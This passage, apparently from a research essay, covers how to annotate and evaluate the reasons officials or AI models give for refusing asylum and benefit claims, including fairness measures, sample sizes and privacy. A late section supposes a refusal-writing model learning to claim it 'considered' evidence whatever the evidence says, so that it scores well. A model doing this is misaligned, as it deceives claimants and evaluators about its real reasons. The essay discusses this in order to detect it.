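In some cases, both labels are still defensible. In Hong Kong, annotators had trouble with a lawyer's statement that the defendant had caused a witness to lose property but had not kept any of it. The statement could be an admission on the defendant's behalf or just an assertion, depending partly on whether the lawyer had authority to bind the defendant. Koref and colleagues say that most of their disagreements were like this and few were clear mistakes.

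Researchers usually have a senior person settle disagreements between annotators. In the tax project, when two students had annotated the same ruling, a law professor chose one student's complete set of labels. This is practical for training software, but it makes a contested label look as certain as an obvious one. Koref's and Habernal's teams also published each annotator's original labels, which seems better for evaluating decisions. If two qualified readers disagree about whether a document supports a refusal, that is some evidence that an official could reasonably have taken either view. A court applying the Canadian test in *Vavilov* would then probably let the official's view stand.

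Keeping the original labels could also help to detect discrimination. An office might be able to defend how it resolved each doubtful point, but if it usually resolved them against one group, it would have to explain why. An assessor could find that pattern only by knowing which points were doubtful.

### Language models as annotators

Language models could do this work far more cheaply than people, but in 2023 they did it badly. Thalken and colleagues gave GPT-4 the definitions of formal and grand reasoning that their annotators had used, and it got an average F1 of 0.22 across the three labels. Adding examples raised this to 0.45. LEGAL-BERT, a much smaller model, reached 0.70 after training on the annotators' labels. With definitions alone, GPT-4 found 81% of the formal paragraphs, but only 23% of the paragraphs it labeled formal actually were.

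More recent models do better, at least on simpler labels. Without special training, Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, chose the same role as the Hong Kong annotators for 77% of sentences. The annotators' kappa of 0.8 means their raw agreement was above 80%, so the model may have been only a few percentage points behind a second trained person. Stronger models available by late 2026 may have closed this gap, but Xuan and colleagues didn't test them.

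Models tend to do poorly on the same labels that people find hard. Habernal and colleagues' best model for argument types had an F1 of 43 out of 100 on that task and 91 on identifying who was speaking. Part of the difference is due to rare argument types, which count as much as common ones in the average but gave the model few examples to learn from. Koref and colleagues report 77.5 for argument types, but their measure also gives credit for correctly leaving a label off, and 87% of their paragraphs contain no argument. For the Dutch rulings, models trained on the annotators' labels scored about 0.67 and did better than small general-purpose models given only instructions and examples.

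Agreement was much lower on which facts matter. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict whether the European Court had found a violation, then compared the words that most influenced the models with those the two experts had highlighted. Kappa was only about 0.1 with either expert. Giving the models the text of the relevant right improved their predictions, raising one F1 score from about 66 to 74, but hardly changed the overlap with the experts. A model can therefore get better at predicting results without relying more on the facts lawyers consider relevant.

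Human disagreement also limits what any such test can prove. Annotators could barely agree on which passages contain arguments from practical consequences, so a model that matched the final labels perfectly would mostly be reproducing the preferences of the person who settled the disputes. If an agency used one model to read every ruling, it would remove differences between assessors, but it could no longer catch a consistent error by comparing their readings.

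### Identifying an argument and judging it

All the labels described so far identify parts of an argument but do not indicate their quality. In the invented asylum refusal discussed earlier, the official wrote that a fear is well founded only if the person has already suffered persecution. This misstates the law, but annotators could still all label it as a legal rule, with a kappa of 1.

Namazov and colleagues come closer to testing quality. They trained a model to predict violations from the facts of European human rights cases and used two automatic techniques to extract the passages that best explained its predictions. For ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, a legal expert also chose passages by hand. A second expert saw only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

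The passages from the first technique failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and those from the second failed both in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The second technique still had the best scores on automatic tests of faithfulness, which measure how much the passages affect the model's prediction. A passage can therefore affect a prediction without giving a reason that a lawyer could accept.

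The team also tested whether language models could replace the second expert. The best result was a kappa of 0.40, from Llama 3.1, on whether the passages were sufficient. With only 30 sets of passages, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. The three models were freely downloadable and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do. A more basic limitation is that one person made all the final expert judgments, so those judgments can't be used to measure how often two experts would agree about quality. Without that figure, it is hard to know what score a model should reach. The expert also judged selected facts, not the Court's own reasoning.

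### Reasoning in one dataset, groups in another

Researchers who study group fairness in law have built different datasets. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, combined four of them:

| Court | Cases | Recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | About 11,000 | Applicant's age and gender, region of the accused state |
| US Supreme Court | 9,262 | Type of respondent, liberal or conservative result |
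| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | More than 85,000 | Language, region, area of law |
| Chinese criminal courts | About 100,000 | Defendant's gender, region |

Chalkidis and colleagues used these data to test whether models classify cases equally well for each group. A researcher could also use the data to compare how often men and women win at the European Court of Human Rights. But these attributes don't show whether the Court gave women worse reasons. In the collections of labelled arguments, the labels cover reasoning but not the sex, age or ethnicity of the people involved.

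*AsyLex*, the Canadian refugee corpus, contains some of both, but software extracted the information and often missed the legal grounds. Researchers could also combine existing datasets. The European cases in *FairLex* come from a 2021 dataset that also includes 50 cases in which experts marked the relevant paragraphs. If those applicants' ages and genders are available, a researcher could compare the marked paragraphs across groups. However, some groups would have only a handful of cases, and the marks show which facts were relevant, not whether the Court dealt with them properly.

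## What a dataset of annotated justifications would need to contain

To judge whether a refusal was justified, an evaluator needs the claimant's file as well as the labelled ruling. The labels cover what the official wrote, and only the file can show what the official left out. Adding claimants' ages and genders to the dataset would not fill that gap. Barale and colleagues suggested marking justifications in the text of decisions but didn't say what else a dataset should hold. The specification below is a proposal, and no existing standard or dataset contains all of it. Its fields are based on what an evaluator would want to find out, and existing datasets provide examples of some of them.

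### The case file

Researchers often use the "facts" section of a ruling as if it were the claimant's file. *LAR-ECHR* (2024), a dataset built from European human rights cases, acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because judges publish only the information that supports their decision. The full record is very hard to get for most cases. *The Law and NLP* (2023) observes that judges usually write up the facts with an outcome in mind. Appeals make the problem worse. According to *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), Swiss courts summarise the facts more heavily at each higher level.

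The dataset should also separate the evidence from the official's conclusions. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) does this by asking language models to infer from the parties' evidence which facts a court will find. The paper suggests that models struggle more when the defendant offers evidence against the claim. Claimants in such disputes also have the greatest need for the official to explain which evidence they believed.

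Some files are already public, such as the American federal court filings in *Pile of Law* (2022), which include the parties' arguments and exhibits. Benefits and asylum files contain private information, so researchers would usually need the agency's cooperation.

### Parts, links and separate judgments

To find where a refusal went wrong, an evaluator needs a label for each step of the justification and a link from each step to whatever supports it. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) provides 59,771 such labels for 1,389 Chinese decisions, or about 43 per decision. That is probably more detail than an evaluator needs. Annotators tend to disagree about fine-grained links, so it seems better to label only the steps that the result depends on.

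Annotators should then judge three things separately:

- Legal validity: whether the official stated and interpreted the law correctly.
- Evidential support: whether the file supports each finding of fact.
- Response: whether the official dealt with the person's central arguments and important evidence.

They should also record whether any fault undermines the result.

*ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) provides the closest existing dataset, which covers 12,375 American decisions in which an appeals office reviewed other officials' handling of work-based immigration petitions. For each legal criterion, it records the first officer's finding and the appeals office's finding separately. The appeals office can find that the petitioner met the criterion, find that the petitioner didn't, or choose one of three other options. A yes-or-no label would have misrecorded the 19.8% of findings in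 which the office declined to decide because another issue settled the case, and the 3.4% in which the petitioner had dropped the point.

The dataset also contains about 9,000 quotations in which the appeals office criticised the first officer. Some officers had demanded evidence that the law didn't require, which is a fault in legal validity. Others had ignored evidence, which is a fault in response. Afsharrad leaves sorting the criticisms by type to other researchers.

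A French dataset offers a useful format for recording responses to arguments. *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) pairs 121,536 legal complaints with the answers that France's Court of Cassation gave them. Software could do the pairing because the Court answers each complaint separately. Most officials don't write that way, so annotators would first have to list the claimant's arguments from the file and then look for an answer to each, with unanswered arguments showing up as gaps in the data.

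### Keeping annotators' labels apart

The dataset should keep every annotator's labels, because some disagreements are legitimate. *Validate Your Authority* (2026), which tests whether models can identify how a court treated an earlier case, accepts more than one reading of the same passage.

Annotators should also work without seeing one another's answers. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (Rehaag, 2026) covers nearly 29,000 Canadian refugee decisions by human officials and judges. A language model recorded details of each case, including whether the person had claimed asylum within a year of first entering Canada. Rehaag then read 100 decisions and checked whether the model's answers were reasonable. All 84 answers about timing were judged reasonable, but in 11 of those decisions Rehaag would have answered "unclear" where the model answered "within a year". If Rehaag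 had labelled the decisions without seeing the model's answers, the labels would have recorded those 11 disagreements.

### Group, decider, date and law

To compare groups, the dataset needs each claimant's attributes, preferably from the application form. Officials might mention a claimant's sexual orientation only when it affects their reasoning, so attributes taken from rulings would be misleadingly incomplete. Existing datasets tend to have either the attributes or the reasons. The data behind *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* cover nearly six million proceedings, with 36 columns about the asylum seeker and 87 about the judge, but nothing about the merits of the claim. Afsharrad's dataset has detailed reasons but no individual demographics, because the government removes personal details before publication.

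Each record should also name the decision-maker and the tribunal. When Barale and colleagues built *AsyLex*, their software could identify the tribunal in only 23,022 of 59,112 documents. One of the two sample records in their paper comes from the Immigration Appeal Division, which hears disputes such as refused family sponsorships, not refugee claims.

The dataset would need to record each decision's date and the law then in force, because a change in the law can make a valid reason invalid. In December 2016, American officials changed the test for waiving the job offer that some immigrants normally need, and a reason that satisfied one version of the test could fail the other. Afsharrad's dataset contains 1,280 decisions under the old test and 3,484 under the new one.

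In March 2026, Canada changed its law on late refugee claims. Officials used to weigh a delay together with the claimant's explanation for it, so a claimant could challenge a refusal that ignored the explanation. Now a claim made more than a year after first entry can't go to the refugee tribunal, whatever the explanation. This rule applies to people who entered after 24 June 2020 and claimed on or after 3 June 2025.

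The record should also include the official guidance in force at the time of the decision. The Immigration and Refugee Board's *Refugee appeals* page lists decisions that its chairperson has chosen as examples for others to follow, including one on Haiti from November 2020 and one on gang violence in El Salvador from July 2022. An official who decided a case in June 2022 did nothing wrong by not following the El Salvador decision, because it had not yet been issued.

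### Extra fields for machine decisions

If software made or drafted the decision, the record also needs:

- the exact inputs and instructions;
- the model's version and settings;
- the results of counterfactual pairs, with several runs of each version;
- whether the model produced the reasons before or after the decision.

The first two let someone else repeat the decision, though perhaps not exactly. Rehaag ran the model twice on 585 decisions with identical settings, and its answers about timing matched 94% of the time. Rehaag chose a freely downloadable model partly because commercial systems can change without users knowing. An agency that relies on a commercial system may be unable to re-create a refusal by the time a claimant appeals.

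The last two help an evaluator judge whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

### A sample record

An evaluator could record the invented refusal of the Iranian woman's asylum claim as follows. Where three answers appear, three annotators gave them independently.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Asylum refused |
| Decider | Official 27, a person working without software |
| Date and law | 14 May 2024; the refugee definition and guidance in force that day |
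| Claimant, from the application form | Woman, 31, Iranian |
| File | Border interview, hearing transcript, clinic's letter, lawyer's arguments |
| Selection | Random sample of one refusal in 20 |
| Interpretation: a fear is well founded only after past persecution | Legally valid? No, no, no |
| Finding: police never detained her. Rests on the March and April dates | Supported by the file? No, no, partly |
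| Conclusion: she is not a refugee. Rests on the interpretation and the finding | Follows from them? Yes, yes, yes |
| Argument: both dates fall in the Iranian month of Farvardin | Answered? No, no, no |
| Evidence: the clinic's letter | Addressed? No, no, no |
| Do the faults undermine the refusal? | Yes, yes, yes |
| Appeal | Allowed because of the interpretation; other points not decided |

A record for the model that refused a woman a hardship payment because of her savings would also contain the three sets of 100 test runs.

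### Measures of justification by group

These records would let an evaluator compare the quality of reasons across groups. The most direct measure is the share of refusals that rest on an unsupported ground:

U(g) = refusals in group g that rest on an unsupported ground / all refusals in group g

A refusal counts toward U if the file doesn't support one of its grounds and the refusal would fail without that ground. In the earlier example of two groups with equal approval rates, U was 0% in group A and 50% in group B.

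Two groups can have the same U, the share of refusals that are unsupported, even when one group is harmed more. Suppose an office refuses 30 of 100 claims in one group and 60 of 100 in another, and U is 20% in both. Unsupported refusals then affect six people in the first group and 12 in the second. An evaluator should therefore also report unsupported refusals per 100 claims.

Other measures would detect different faults:

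| Measure | Calculation for each group | Example of what it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal error | Refusals that depend on a misreading of the law, divided by all refusals | Officials misapply a rule on religious persecution to one faith |
| Unanswered arguments | Central arguments without an answer, divided by all central arguments | Officials ignore explanations from one nationality |
| Uneven enforcement | People refused on a ground, divided by everyone whose file establishes it | Officials overlook excess income in one group |
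| Doubts resolved against claimants | Points decided against the claimant, divided by all points on which annotators split | Officials give one group the benefit of the doubt |
| Idle grounds (machines only) | Refusals that remain when the evaluator removes the only stated ground, divided by refusals tested | A model cites savings but relies on addresses |

To measure uneven enforcement, the dataset must include files from successful claims, even where nobody wrote reasons for them.

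A gap between groups in any of these measures doesn't by itself show unfair treatment. One group's lawyers may raise more arguments per case, which gives officials more to overlook. Equal figures don't show fair treatment either, since an office treats every group badly if 30% of the refusals in each group rest on unsupported grounds.

### How many decisions an evaluator needs

Suppose 20% of refusals in one group and 30% in another rest on unsupported grounds. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting one when none exists. The number of refusals needed from each group is:

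n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance. For rates of 0.20 and 0.30, n is about 293.

This assumes perfect annotators. If they mislabel 15% of supported grounds as unsupported, and 15% of unsupported grounds as supported, they will report:

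- 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 29% in the first group;
- 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 36% in the second.

The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, and the number needed more than doubles. Using the majority view of three annotators recovers some of the loss:

| Who labels each refusal | Reported rates | Refusals per group | Readings per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect annotator | 20% and 30% | 293 | 293 |
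| One annotator, wrong 15% of the time | 29% and 36% | 702 | 702 |
| Majority of three such annotators | 23.6% and 32.4% | 409 | 1,227 |

Having three annotators read each file reduces the number of refusals the dataset needs but increases the total reading time. An evaluator who only wants to compare groups, and can easily get more files, would do better to have one person read each. Several people would still need to read a sample of the files to estimate how often annotators disagree. A majority vote also helps less if annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

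More data can't fix annotation errors that differ between groups. Suppose 20% of the stated grounds are unsupported in both groups, and annotators catch all of these but also wrongly reject 5% of the supported grounds in group A and 15% in group B, perhaps because they know less about group B's countries. They will report that 24% of grounds are unsupported in group A and 32% in group B, and a larger sample will make this false gap look more certain. Hiding each person's group from annotators would help, but it isn't possible in an asylum claim based on religion. In that case, an evaluator could give different annotators versions of a file that differ only in the religion and see whether their labels differ.

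The formula also treats each refusal as independent. If a few officials wrote most of the refusals, their personal habits could look like a difference between groups. If each official wrote 20 refusals, all for one group, and refusals by the same official had a correlation of 0.05, the evaluator would need about 1,370 refusals per group instead of 702.

Published decisions may include too few cases involving small groups. In Rehaag's 20 years of Federal Court data, only 43 late claims about sexual orientation or gender identity had a clear result.

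### Which decisions become public

Even a large sample can mislead if an agency publishes an unusual selection of its decisions. These are the sources in Rehaag's study:

| Source | Years | Decisions | Which ones appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions published by the refugee board | 2006–2020 | 6,198 | A small fraction, mostly refusals |
| First decisions obtained through access to information requests | 2019–2024 | 927 | Grants only |
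| Refugee Appeal Division | 2013–2025 | 14,156 | Mostly claimants who had lost |
| Federal Court | 2006–2025 | 7,571 | Mostly claimants who had lost and got permission to go to court |

About three-quarters of these decisions come from appeals or court reviews. For much of the period, the board usually gave no written reasons when it granted protection, which partly explains why the first row contains so few grants. The board stopped publishing first decisions in 2020, and the Refugee Law Lab's *RPD Bulk Decisions Dataset* page therefore describes that collection as a legacy dataset. The same research group obtained the 927 grants through access to information requests.

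Combining the first two rows wouldn't produce a representative sample. They overlap for only two years, and the ratio of grants to refusals depends on what the board chose to publish and what researchers asked for.

Appeals can distort comparisons in a less obvious way. Suppose officials refuse 100 people in each of two groups and give 20 in each group bad reasons. Group A has better access to lawyers, who can spot bad reasons:

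| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Badly reasoned refusals appealed | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Well-reasoned refusals appealed | 25 of 80 | 25 of 80 |
| Share of appealed refusals with bad reasons | 37.5% | 16.7% |

Officials treated both groups alike, but group B had less chance of correcting the officials' mistakes. An evaluator who saw only the appeals would wrongly conclude that officials treated group A worse.

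Rehaag deals with selection by comparing claims only within each source, but acknowledges that this doesn't remove selection inside a source. It would be better for the agency to draw a random sample of all decisions, including grants and refusals that nobody appealed. The agency could include extra cases from small groups if it recorded each case's chance of selection, so that evaluators could adjust for it.

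In Canada, officials now assess, usually on paper, the late claims that can't go to the tribunal, and the government doesn't publish those assessments. Rehaag recommends publishing large numbers of them and making the rest easier for researchers to obtain.

### Appeal results as imperfect labels

An evaluator who treated every successful appeal as proof of bad reasons and every failed one as proof of good reasons would save a lot of work, but would wrongly count as good many reasons that the appeals office criticised. In Afsharrad's data, the appeals office disagreed at least partly with the first officer in 5,137 records, but only 1,649 ended with a successful appeal or a new decision by the first office. In at least 2,375 records, the appeals office criticised the officer's reasons and still dismissed or rejected the case. The "reversal rates" of 36% to 54% that Afsharrad reports for different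 offices probably include partial disagreements, since far fewer appeals succeeded.

Such results are possible because this appeals office decides each case afresh and upholds a refusal if it finds another good reason for it. Canadian judges applying *Vavilov* normally send the case back instead of supplying a better reason, so the same faulty refusal could produce different labels in the two systems. An appeal can also succeed because of evidence that the first official never saw. The record should therefore include the standard of review and the reviewer's own reasons.

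Differences in appeal success between groups are just as hard to interpret. Rehaag found that, among late claims, 28% of appeals involving gender-based persecution, sexual orientation or gender identity succeeded, compared with 19% of other appeals. Officials may have wrongly held delay against the first group, delay may be a weaker sign of a bad claim in such cases, or people may have appealed different kinds of refusals. Rehaag's data can't distinguish between these explanations. Labels on the original refusals could help by showing whether officials more often ignored the first group's reasons for waiting.

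### Refugees' privacy

Publishing a refugee's file could help the government that persecuted them find them or their family. *Online publication of court records* (2020) distinguishes the facts in a ruling, which disclose someone's personal story, from the legal reasoning, which isn't specific to the parties. Publishing only the reasoning would be safer, but then nobody could check it against the evidence.

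Removing names is not enough to make the documents anonymous, because other fields can also identify people. Few *AsyLex* documents record a hearing in Winnipeg, for instance, so combining that location with the year, nationality and sexual orientation might identify one person. Software can also miss names. The *AsyLex* documents were already partly anonymous when Barale and colleagues collected them, but some still contained identifying details. The team used software to find the remaining names, and one of its models scored 85.7 out of 100 on that task, so it probably missed some.

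Removing more details can destroy the evidence. Rehaag couldn't establish the timing of 27% of claims, largely because tribunals had redacted dates or the Federal Court had left them out. In the sample record, deleting the dates would hide both the supposed contradiction and the explanation for it. Shifting every date by the same number of days would preserve the gap between them, but might put them in different Iranian months and make a true explanation look false.

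It seems safer to let trained annotators read the original files under secure conditions and to publish results only for groups large enough to protect individuals. Outsiders would then have to trust whoever holds the files, as they did when Amsterdam ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own records. It would therefore be better for an independent body to hold the files than the agency under evaluation.

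### The cost of expert labels

For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of models on practical legal work, 39 legal experts prepared questions and reference answers for 850 Chinese cases. Each item took about three hours. If reading a refusal and its file took as long, labelling 702 refusals from each of two groups would take about 4,200 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

Language models are much cheaper. Afsharrad extracted information from all 12,375 decisions for about $1,300, or roughly ten cents each. Two separate extractions differed on at least one important field in 27.5% of records, and a stronger model resolved those conflicts. Experts then checked 500 records and found all of them correct and reasonable. Rehaag's model processed 30,467 decisions in about 17 hours on a single server.

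These models mostly recorded what a decision already stated. Comparing a decision with the evidence is a different task, and good results on one don't prove that a model can do the other. A practical compromise would be for a model to label every case, and for experts to label a random sample from each group without seeing the model's answers. The evaluator could then estimate the model's errors in each group and correct for them. If the model wrongly changes 15% of labels in each direction, for instance, the corrected rate is:

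true rate = (reported rate − 0.15) / 0.70

Correcting for the model's errors changes a reported rate of 29% to 20%. The correction doesn't reduce the number of cases needed, and it is only as accurate as the estimate of those errors.

### Reasons written to score well

Agencies and developers may learn to improve their scores without improving their decisions. Afsharrad warns that people could use the immigration data to write petitions that exploit weaknesses in the process without meeting the legal standard. Similarly, if annotators give credit for mentioning evidence, a model that writes refusals might learn to say it has "considered the clinic's letter and given it little weight", whatever the letter contains, and officials could do the same with a template.

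Afsharrad also proposes using the dataset to train legal models. This could make them better at detecting errors, but evaluators couldn't then test them on the same cases. Evaluators should withhold test labels from developers and regularly add new cases.

An evaluator could change the file to test whether a sentence about the evidence depends on what the evidence is. For example, the clinic's letter could be replaced with a hospital record that describes injuries from torture in detail. If the model still gives the evidence "little weight", the sentence is probably a stock phrase. For human officials, an evaluator could look for identical wording in refusals of cases with very different evidence.

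Evaluators should also check whether better scores accompany better decisions. If unsupported refusals fall from 30% to 5% but the agency refuses the same people as before, it may have learned only to write more carefully. That would be an improvement if the refusals were right. To find out whether they were, experts could decide a fresh sample of cases from the files before seeing the agency's results or reasons.
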